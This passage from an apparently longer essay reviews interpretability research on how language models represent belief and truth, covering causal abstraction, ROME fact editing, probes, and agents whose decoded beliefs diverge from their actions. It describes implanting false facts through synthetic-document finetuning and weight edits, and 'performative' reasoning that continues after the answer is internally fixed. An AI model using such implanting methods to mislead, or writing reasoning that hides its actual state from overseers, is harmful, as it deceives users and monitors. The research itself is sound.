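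Because of the dispute, researchers testing a truth direction have good reason to also swap the whole activation between inputs that differ only in truth. If swapping only the direction changes the answer but swapping the whole activation doesn't, the model probably doesn't use that direction as hypothesized.

### When the alignment does the computation

DAS swaps linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a model might encode truth non-linearly. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows that if researchers can use any reversible map to find the variables, successful swaps provide no information about the network.

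The network that holds b and c and outputs c shows how this can happen. Take the false hypothesis that the network represents whether a statement is true (b) and whether popular opinion is right about it (e), and outputs b·e. This gives the correct output on every input, because e = b·c and b·(b·c) = c. It also predicts that swapping b between a true statement and a false one will reverse the output. To test the prediction, a researcher could translate the activations with the map

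φ(b, c) = (b, b·c)

then swap the first number and translate back. For a true statement that most people accept, the activation is (1, 1), and φ leaves it as (1, 1). Swapping in −1 from a false statement gives (−1, 1), which translates back to (−1, −1). The output changes from +1 to −1, as predicted. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so the false hypothesis has an accuracy of 100%. The network still doesn't use b. The map changed c whenever the researcher changed b.

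No swap along a single linear direction can do this. If we copy from (−1, 1) into (1, 1) along a direction at an angle θ to the b axis, the output becomes 1 − sin 2θ. This is never below 0, but the hypothesis predicts −1.

Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some reversible map makes every swap agree with the algorithm. The proof assumes that:

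- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- each layer gives different activations to different inputs;
- each layer has at least one activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

If every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table that returns, for each swap, an activation that leads to the predicted answer.

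Researchers can also learn such maps in practice. In the task with Mary and John, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in Pythia language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the map must have supplied the computation. Pythia 410M began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but one non-linear map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps improved roughly in line with the model's performance and were nearly perfect only at the end.

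Non-linear maps can also erase differences between layers. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare pairs, much like the one in the causal abstraction example. Linear maps worked much worse in its third layer than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network no longer used the intermediate results by then. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in all three layers.

Testing on new inputs helps to some extent. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map had low accuracy. But φ is a simple formula that works on every input, so it would pass any test of this kind. Good generalization therefore rules out a lookup table, but not every map that itself performs the computation attributed to the network.

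Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the theorem, but it requires assuming that the model encodes each variable in a linear subspace, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. If a model encoded truth in some other way, DAS could fail to find a state that the model uses. The hypothesis may also hold for one description of a property and not for another, as with the colour and ownership of the discs in Othello-GPT.

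There is still a good reason to prefer linear maps, much as there is for linear probes. A linear map can do little computation itself, whereas φ multiplies b by c, which the network never does. Sutter and colleagues are also inclined to trust the linear results, but say they can't justify this formally. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task.

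Geiger and colleagues recount a similar problem in philosophy. An early view was that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right order. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, so Chalmers also required the causal relations among the system's parts to match. The results for non-linear maps show that even this requirement is weak if one can choose the parts freely.

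A linear method can still lead to mistakes, as the swap along (1, 1)/√2 did. The best protection is to avoid learning a map where possible. Prakash and colleagues copied whole activations between stories without training a direction or map, so neither the subspace illusion nor an overly flexible alignment can explain why the model answered "beer".

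## Changing the weights and context around a state

Erasure, steering and patching change an activation but not the weights applied to it. Researchers can also keep the activation fixed and change the weights or context around it. If b is the fixed activation, this means changing the weight w in the network y = w·b. In y = g·b, it means changing g, another activation, which can differ from one question to the next.

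### One stored value and two questions

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Each prompt ended with "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is", and the model had to supply the colour. The order of the first two sentences varied, so a model could not succeed by always repeating the last colour mentioned.

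These models process text from left to right, so the activations at the word "blue" are the same whichever question follows. A probe on those activations must therefore give the same reading for both questions, even though the model answers "blue" to one and "red" to the other.

To find out what makes the difference, Steele and colleagues used distributed alignment search to identify two kinds of subspace. The first, which they call a value slot, controls which colour the model gives. When they trained a slot only on questions about the character's belief, swapping it changed answers about reality almost as well, and vice versa. The slot therefore seems to encode a colour but not whether that colour is believed or real.

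The second kind, a router, acts at the last token of the question. To test it, the researchers copied part of the activation from another prompt, which stated a belief or a fact about a different object in a different colour. The model should answer with the other prompt's colour if this part carried a colour, and with a colour from its own prompt if it only selected between belief and reality. Copying in a belief router made the model give the colour Anna believed the object to be when it would otherwise have given the real one, and a reality router did the opposite. Both worked every time, and the model never gave the other prompt's colour.

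| Model | Value slot's effect on the other kind of question | Answers flipped by the right router | Largest effect of the wrong router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.95 | 100% | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 100% | 0.00 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.87 | 100% | 0.01 |

The second column gives the slot's effect as a share of its effect on the kind of question it was trained on (a random subspace scored about 0.03). The last column gives the wrong router's effect as a share of the right router's.

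Distributed alignment search can find directions that a model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed the routers from otherwise unchanged runs. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the router that matched the question reduced correct answers about belief from 95.6% to 0% and about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model ordinarily uses the routers, at least for short prompts like these.

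The evidence for a shared store of values is weaker. The paper performs the slot swap at the answer token, where a subspace might just carry the colour the model is about to give. Swapping that colour would also change both kinds of answer. The result held at five layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a smaller Qwen model, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

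In one version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a linear probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished colours that came from the sentence about belief from those that came from the one about reality. Swapping the value slot has the same effect on both kinds of answer, which is evidence against an account the probe alone might suggest, that this label is part of the value and determines when the model gives it. The label may still matter, because the router presumably needs something at the colour words to tell the two colours apart.

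We can summarize the router's role with the formula

y = g·b + (1 − g)·r

where b is the colour Anna believes the cup to be, r is its real colour, and g is 1 for a question about Anna and 0 for a question about reality. The same stored value therefore determines the answer to one question and has no effect on the answer to the other. Anna's belief is only an attributed one, but a model's own representation of truth could work similarly, for instance by controlling its answers to factual questions but not the lines it writes for a character in a play. If a researcher steers such a state and nothing happens, the reason may be that the prompt has routed the output to something else.

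The context also affects what would change the stored value. Sometimes the prompt stated Anna's belief, and sometimes the model had to infer it from whom she had seen painting the cup. Changing whom she had seen reversed the inferred belief in 99% of cases in Qwen 2.5 7B, but adding a similar sentence after a stated belief never changed the answer. In the models without instruction training, a subspace trained on one type of belief had at least 74% of its usual effect on the other type. So two beliefs can have similar representations when the model answers, but new evidence can affect them differently.

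A model may also report a colour and act on it through different subspaces. In *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), the model either reported an object's colour or applied a rule that assigned objects to recipients by colour. Swapping the subspace for reports changed every report but almost none of the assignments, and swapping the other subspace did the reverse. An experimenter can therefore change the colour a model reports without changing how it uses that colour. This doesn't show that the model stores the colour twice, because the second subspace may just carry the recipient's name.

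### Moving activations between models

Unlike a router, which can change with every question, weights change only through training. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how fine-tuning a model, or training it further on new data, affects a mechanism inside it. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama 7B gave the right object 66% of the time. Goat 7B and FLoat 7B, two versions of Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic, were right 82% of the time, although the task involved no arithmetic.

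Prakash and colleagues replaced the outputs of all but 72 of Llama's attention heads with averages, and the model still did the task as well as before. The same 72 heads reached 73% accuracy in Goat and 72% in FLoat, two fine-tuned versions of Llama, whereas random groups of heads almost never gave the right answer. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have kept most of the existing mechanism and improved it.

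They then gave the same prompt to Llama and a fine-tuned model, and replaced the outputs of some of Llama's heads with those of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. This is activation patching between models instead of between inputs, so Llama's weights process another model's activations. Llama's accuracy improved most when they patched the heads that attend to the right object and pass its identity to the final token. With these heads' outputs from Goat or FLoat, Llama was as accurate as the fine-tuned model.

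That patch may just have imported the better model's answer, because these heads act almost directly on the answer. Patching the outputs of heads that pass on the right object's position in the list was more informative. It also made Llama considerably more accurate, and here Llama's own later heads had to use the imported position to find the object. This suggests that the state played the same role in Llama as in the model that produced it, despite their different weights.

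This result wasn't guaranteed, since fine-tuning could have changed how the model encodes positions. If this kind of compatibility is common, a probe direction from a model may often remain useful after light fine-tuning. But Prakash and colleagues tested only one task and three fine-tuned models, and they say that more tasks and models must be tested to find out whether the result is typical.

### Editing one fact in the weights

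Fine-tuning can change millions of weights at once. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead tried to change a single fact. They first looked for the activations that matter when GPT-2 XL completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", using a method called causal tracing. It compares three runs:

1. A clean run, in which the model gives the right answer, "Seattle".
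2. A corrupted run, in which random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" makes the right answer less likely.
3. A restored run, which is the same as the corrupted run except that one activation has its value from the clean run.

The effect of an activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by 8.7 points. The small neural networks inside the middle layers contributed much more to this effect than attention did, so Meng and colleagues proposed that those networks recall facts about the subject.

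To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Each of these small networks computes a vector k and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce its output. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject and Wk as a value that contains information about it. To give the key k* a new value v*, it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

C records how keys vary together in ordinary text, which helps limit the edit's effect on other facts. For example, suppose W and C leave every vector unchanged, k* is (1, 0) and v* is (0, 1). Then Λ is (−1, 1), and the new matrix turns a key (p, q) into (0, p + q). The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended, and the unrelated key (0, 1) gives the same value as before. But a subject with the partly similar key (0.6, 0.8) now gets the value (0, 1.4), so an edit can also affect similar subjects.

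ROME worked well on GPT-2 XL. After an edit, the model always gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one on the original prompt, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician", but it didn't describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor.

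ROME, however, changes the state itself and leaves the later layers that read it unchanged. It first searches for an activation that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that the subject's name produces that activation. If weights encode dispositional attitudes, as Chalmers suggests, ROME changes something like a disposition to form a particular judgement. For a single prompt, though, its effect is close to that of replacing the activation directly.

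It is also questionable whether these edits change beliefs. Someone who came to believe that Pierre Curie was a doctor would also expect to find him on a list of doctors. But Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME did much worse when tested on symmetrical relations and synonyms, and concluded that ROME edits what looks more like brittle patterns of wording than factual knowledge.

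### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

The success of ROME seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this by checking whether edits work better in the layers where tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then edited each fact in several different layers. Their main measure of success was

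(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises p from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13 for edits to layer 6, ROME's default in this model, and close to zero for edits to most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

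These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was above 0.96 in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Other measures of success gave similar results. Tracing therefore seems a poor guide to where to edit, even when edits don't always succeed.

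Both methods can be right. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is +1 for a certain fact and x₂ is always 0. Causal tracing will correctly identify x₁ as carrying the fact. But an editor can reverse the output from +1 to −1 by changing the weights so that x₂ becomes −2, leaving x₁ unchanged. A real model has many places where an edit could do this, because its layers add their results to the residual stream. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do.

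A successful edit therefore shows that changing some weights can control an answer, but not that those weights previously contained the belief that produced the original answer. In the example, a probe on x₁ would give the same reading after the edit, because the original representation is still there.

### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Researchers can now make a model accept a false claim more effectively by training it on many documents that take the claim for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method, synthetic document finetuning, with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, which makes targeted edits to weights as ROME does. The study used 24 false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), and tested most of them on Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, the finetuning data contained 40,000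 generated documents and as many ordinary web pages.

Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models used the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The researchers then challenged the models, for example by telling them to reason from first principles or having another model argue against them. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, whereas fine-tuned models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. One model fine-tuned to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

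Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or fine-tuning, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the original true statement as false. The main exceptions were again facts that contradicted basic knowledge. The probe therefore gave similar readings for prompted and fine-tuned models, even though the models behaved very differently when challenged.

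The challenge may have changed what the prompted model represented as true, or it may have left that state alone and stopped it from controlling the answer. The probe readings came from multiple-choice questions outside the debates, so they can't distinguish these explanations. If a probe run during a debate still read "true" while the model retracted its claim, that would favour the second explanation.

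Stricter probes gave different results. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained probes to separate false statements from true ones on 59 of 60 topics (the 40 implanted facts and 20 others), and tested each probe on the remaining topic. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but failed to do so for every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended and for three of the five about plausible earlier events.

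One probe can classify an implanted claim as true while another classifies the same claim as false. Slocum and colleagues point out that the second probe might be detecting a quirk of the generated documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, rather than the model's disbelief. To find out which probe's result is relevant to the model's behaviour, researchers would have to intervene on each probe's direction and see what changes.

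### A two-by-two test

Researchers can test a state and its surroundings together by changing each one alone and then both at once. Suppose b is 1 when the state is present and 0 when it is absent, and w is 1 when the later-layer weights that read the state are intact and 0 when researchers have altered them. Let y be 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. If y = w·b, the behaviour occurs only when both b and w are 1. The table compares y in this case with three other possibilities.

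| What produces the behaviour | State present, weights intact | State absent, weights intact | State present, weights altered | State absent, weights altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This state, through these weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state, through other weights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another state, through these weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Another state, through other weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

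The first combination checks that the model normally shows the behaviour. The second is the usual erasure or patching experiment, which tests whether the behaviour depends on the state. When the weights are altered but the state is still present, as in Sam's case, a probe gives the same reading. If the behaviour disappears, that suggests it depended on the altered weights.

Changing both the weights and the context helps detect backup mechanisms. If the behaviour survives either change alone but not both, the model probably has two ways to produce it.

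The result in the first row could also occur if the state works through other weights and altering these ones damages the model so badly that the behaviour disappears anyway. Reversing the state and the weights instead of removing them would help to rule this out. If b and w can each be +1 or −1, reversing either one changes the output from +1 to −1, but reversing both restores it to +1. General damage would be unlikely to restore the original output. The lookback experiments showed the same pattern with a pointer and the stored number it had to match.

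When effects multiply, neither the state nor its surroundings has a fixed share of the responsibility for the behaviour. In the first row, removing either one eliminates the behaviour, so each could claim 100% of the credit. Smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose b rises from 1 to 2 and w rises from 1 to 3, so that y rises from 1 to 6. If b changes first, it adds 1 and w then adds 4. If w changes first, it adds 2 and b then adds 3. The share of the increase due to b is therefore one fifth or three fifths, depending on the order. In general,

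Δy = w₀·Δb + b₀·Δw + Δw·Δb

where w₀ and b₀ are the starting values and Δ means the change in a quantity. Here the three terms are 1, 2 and 2. The last term exists only because both changed, so it can't belong to either one. If the output were w + b instead, there would be no such term, and the order wouldn't matter.

One could try to avoid this by using logarithms, since log 6 = log 2 + log 3. This assigns about 39% of the change to b and 61% to w, whichever changes first. But the percentages depend on how much b and w change, and the method doesn't work when either is zero or negative. We can still say what changing b does for a given w, and how that effect depends on w.

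### Changing the weights without changing the state

On a fixed text, researchers can change how a model uses a state without changing the state itself by altering only the layers after it. But once the altered model generates a different word, that word becomes part of its input and changes the activations that follow. Researchers therefore have to compare the original and altered models on identical text.

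Ordinary fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it usually changes the earlier layers as well. If a fine-tuned model behaves differently, it may have a different state, or its later layers may use the same state differently. Patching activations between models can help separate these possibilities. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy was 66% with its own activations and about 82% with activations from the fine-tuned models, for the best set of heads. The fine-tuned models reached 82% with their own activations. The remaining test would be to put Llama's activations into a fine-tuned model. If accuracy then fell to 66%, the whole improvement would depend on the activations that were replaced. A smaller drop would mean that the fine-tuned model had some other way to compensate.

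A failed patch between models is hard to interpret, though. If two models encode truth with opposite signs and read it with opposite weights, both affirm true statements, but putting either model's b into the other reverses the output. Someone who saw only the failed patch might wrongly conclude that one model lacks the state.

Changing the weights while keeping the prompt the same doesn't solve the problem either. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as true. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in the tag, and tested it on new ones. They counted a response as showing belief if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses met this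 criterion, compared with 86% after training on ten thousand facts. Part of this difference is in whether the models mention their source, because the original model almost always did so when it followed a tagged claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while the original and trained models processed the same answers, all written by the trained model. The lens detected many more signs of falsity in the original model than in the trained one, where a false claim looked much like a true one. Training had therefore changed what the lens detected as well as the model's behaviour, and the comparison can't show how much the first change contributed to the second.

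The trained model also gave up its claims more readily when challenged than models fine-tuned on a single fact did, although the lens readings for the two were similar. This may mean the same kind of state has less influence when the claim comes from the prompt. But Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the original model, so it could also have missed signs of disbelief that training had moved to a different direction.

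## Agents whose decoded beliefs and actions come apart

Most of the experiments so far asked a model for a word or a short answer. When a language model acts as an agent, choosing a series of actions in an environment, researchers can check whether each action makes sense given what a probe decodes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They could often decode information the agent needed even when it chose a bad action.

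### A grid with a key and a door

The agent moves up, down, left or right through a 9×9 grid of walls and open cells. It has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the prompt includes the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, so the agent doesn't have to remember anything. The model writes out its reasoning and then names a move. Okcu and colleagues recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 attempts. For comparison, they also had the model choose a move without reasoning first.

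They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes used the last three tokens of either the prompt (before reasoning) or the reasoning (after it). The key and door probes were linear, but the position probe was a small neural network, which could have computed more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy on combinations of position, key and door that were not in the training data.

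| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Whether the door is open | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Exact position | 34.8 | 13.1 |
| Position to within one step | 95.5 | 60.8 |

Random guessing would get the exact position right 2.6% of the time, so even the worst of these readings contains some information about it. All of them became less accurate after reasoning, but the position may still have been available to the model. The last few tokens of the reasoning may have more to do with the chosen move than with the agent's position, and the model could still attend to the grid in the prompt. For 15 states, the researchers also asked the model directly which neighbouring cells were walls. It answered correctly every time, while probes on the original activations were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on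 the direction.

### Calculating the gap

An action conflicts with a belief only if we assume something about what the agent wants. Okcu and colleagues inferred this from the agent's own moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Let V(s, a) be the value that the agent places on the state it would reach by taking action a in state s. They modelled the probability of each action as

p(a | s) = exp V(s, a) / Σ exp V(s, a′)

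where the sum covers the four possible moves. They then chose the values that made the agent's actual moves as probable as possible, with one set for moves made before reasoning and another for moves made after it.

The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent loses by not taking the best action for its decoded belief:

R = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

Here a is the action the agent took, the maximum is over all four actions a′, and E is the average over the possible states, weighted by the probes' probabilities. Suppose the probes give an 80% probability that the agent is in cell A and 20% that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 5 from A and 0 from B, and moving right is worth 1 from A and 4 from B. The expected value is 4.0 for moving up and 1.6 for moving right, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 2.4.

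The agent also loses some value because it is uncertain which cell it is in. An agent that knew its cell would move up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 4.8. That is 0.8 more than it could get by always moving up, a difference Okcu and colleagues call the value of perfect state information. The table gives the averages they found, including the entropy of the decoded belief, which is higher when the belief is less certain.

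| Average per decision | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Sum of the two | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

After reasoning, the gap between the agent's decoded belief and its actions was smaller, but the decoded belief was less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without improving its estimate of its state.

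But a less precise belief tends to reduce the gap by itself. If the probes in the example gave A and B a probability of 50% each, moving up and moving right would both have an expected value of 2.5. The gap for moving right would fall from 2.4 to zero, and the value of knowing the state would rise from 0.8 to 2.0, even though the agent's action and values hadn't changed. The sum of the gap and the value of knowing the state doesn't tend to fall just because the belief is less precise, and it fell much less than the gap did, by about 15% over all decisions and 4% in new states.

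The gap also depends heavily on the inferred values. It follows from the formula for p(a | s) that

V(s, a′) − V(s, a) = log [p(a′ | s) / p(a | s)]

so the gap measures how much more probable the fitted values make the best action than the one the agent took. An average gap of 0.467 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6, and 0.268 to about 1.3. A gap can therefore arise because the values are wrong and not because the agent ignored a belief. If the values rated every cell equally, on the other hand, the gap would be zero whatever the agent did. On new states, the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, when guessing among four moves would give 25%. Okcu and colleagues themselves say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

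Some of their other evidence doesn't depend on the inferred values. In three decisions, the agent tried to walk into a wall, yet when the researchers asked the model about that direction in a separate run, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Walking into a wall serves no obvious goal. But these were only three cases, picked because the agent had failed, and the question may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it chose the move.

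For 46 other decisions, the researchers stopped the reasoning at many points and asked the model six questions about the key, the door and the neighbouring cells. The model's preferred move changed from an optimal one to a worse one 161 times, and the model answered all six questions correctly throughout 66 of these changes. A mistake about the key, the door or an adjacent wall therefore can't easily explain those 66 changes, though a mistake about the longer route could.

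### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's choice. In one experiment, they took the prompt from one decision and added the start of the reasoning from another decision, which had ended in a different move. The model gave that move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they added, and gave the original move only 0.13 to 0.16.

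The researchers could also redirect the agent by interrupting its reasoning and adding one sentence claiming that its second choice was the correct move. The agent always switched to its second choice when it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

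Neither result shows that the text changed the model's moves by changing its beliefs about the grid. The borrowed reasoning may have led the model to represent itself as being in a different cell, or it may only have made one move seem more likely. The added sentence named the move, so the model could have followed it without changing those beliefs.

Editing activations worked much less well. The researchers chose to edit those at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far because a nonlinear probe could use them to estimate how decisive the model was, meaning how concentrated its probability was on one move. The probe's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with decisiveness, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on length.

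| Edit to the 12-token window | Switched to the intended move (%) |
|---|---|
| Add a steering vector for the move | 3.6 |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 3.6 |
| Swap in a low-dimensional part of another run's activations | 0.0 |
| Replace all the activations with another run's (best layer) | 20.8 |

The steering vector did no better than the random control. Even replacing the whole window usually failed, perhaps because the model could still attend to the unchanged prompt and earlier reasoning. As with edits to stored facts, intervening where information is easy to decode may be a poor way to change behaviour.

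These edits targeted the choice of move, not the decoded beliefs about position, key or door. Replacing the whole window would also have replaced any information it held about the agent's state, but the researchers don't report what their state probes read after the swap. The weak effects therefore don't show that those beliefs don't influence the agent's actions. Testing this is also harder because the prompt states whether the agent has the key. If researchers changed the model's belief about the key at the end of the reasoning, the model could look up the answer in the prompt again. They would probably have to change it at the tokens that contain this information, and across many layers, as Li and colleagues did with the board in Othello-GPT. If the agent then headed for the locked door without collecting the key, it would be acting on the altered belief.

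### Recognizing an answer without giving it

Something similar can happen when a model answers questions. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes worked best at the words containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probe's AUROC on Mistral 7B Instruct's answers to trivia questions was 0.85 at those words and 0.71 at the end of the response.

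Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe scored as most likely to be correct. This barely changed accuracy when the model already gave the right answer most of the time. Accuracy rose much more, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, when the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or when a right and a wrong answer were about equally common. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently give an incorrect one, and suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring the truth.

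The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its choices do. Similarly, someone who can't recall a name may recognize it in a list. The probe reads each answer after the model has written it, and compares activations from 30 separate runs, so the right answer might be represented only in the runs that produced it. To show that the model represented the right answer while writing a wrong one, researchers would have to decode the right answer from the run that went wrong.

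The decoded state also arises too late to have caused the answer, and it may be several states rather than one. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred between some tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, but otherwise rarely did better than a measure based only on the model's output probabilities. A probe that detects arithmetic mistakes may therefore be reading a different state from one that detects mistakes about capital cities.

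### Answers that are decodable before the reasoning reaches them

Models that reason in text before answering can also show the opposite pattern, where the final answer can be decoded while the model still writes as if the question were open. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Theater*, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They compared three ways to predict the model's final answer from unfinished reasoning: using a probe, interrupting the model to make it answer at once, and giving the text so far to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asking which answer the model had reached.

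Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance, probably because no single token in a long text reliably carries the answer. Boppana and colleagues instead used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's activations and then combine them.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions require only recall, the probe and the interrupted model could predict the final answer early in the reasoning, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, respectively.

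They describe reasoning as performative when the model keeps deliberating in text after a probe can decode its answer. In one example, the probe gave the final answer a probability of more than 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term in question, and went through all four options three times. In another example, about Python 3, the probe at first favoured an answer based on Python 2, but its reading changed when the reasoning reached the difference between the two versions.

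The probe's labels were the model's own final answers, whether right or wrong, so it may be detecting something closer to an intention to answer "B" than a belief that B is true. If the model gives the same answer when interrupted partway through its reasoning, it didn't need the rest of the reasoning to reach that answer. But this doesn't show that the decoded state produced the answer, because the question could have caused both separately.

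Timing also doesn't show whether the decoded beliefs drive the text. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider an answer in its text soon after a large change in the probe's reading. For GPT-OSS, changes in the text tended to come before changes in the probe's reading. These results varied with how "large" and "soon" were defined. In a broader comparison with a clearer result, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization about half as often per step when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 against 0.045).

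The agent in the grid also settled on its moves early. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning repeatedly and found that, in a typical decision, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly stated the choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

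All three studies start from a decoded state and examine why the model's behaviour departs from it. Some philosophers would say they should start from the behaviour instead. According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that, on this view, the system's internal states are not directly relevant. Dispositionalism, a closely related view, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true.

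Suppose an agent always acts as if a door were open, although a probe's output is "closed". On either view, that output doesn't show that the agent believes the door is closed. The agent has information about the door that it doesn't believe, so its belief matches its actions but not the probe's output. The agent that walked into walls is a harder case, because answering questions is also behaviour. Its answers suggest that it believed the way was blocked, but its moves suggest that it didn't.

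A more moderate position is that internal readings are useful but need support from behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026) defend this position in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, using the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, and argue consistently on that basis, while privately doubting it.

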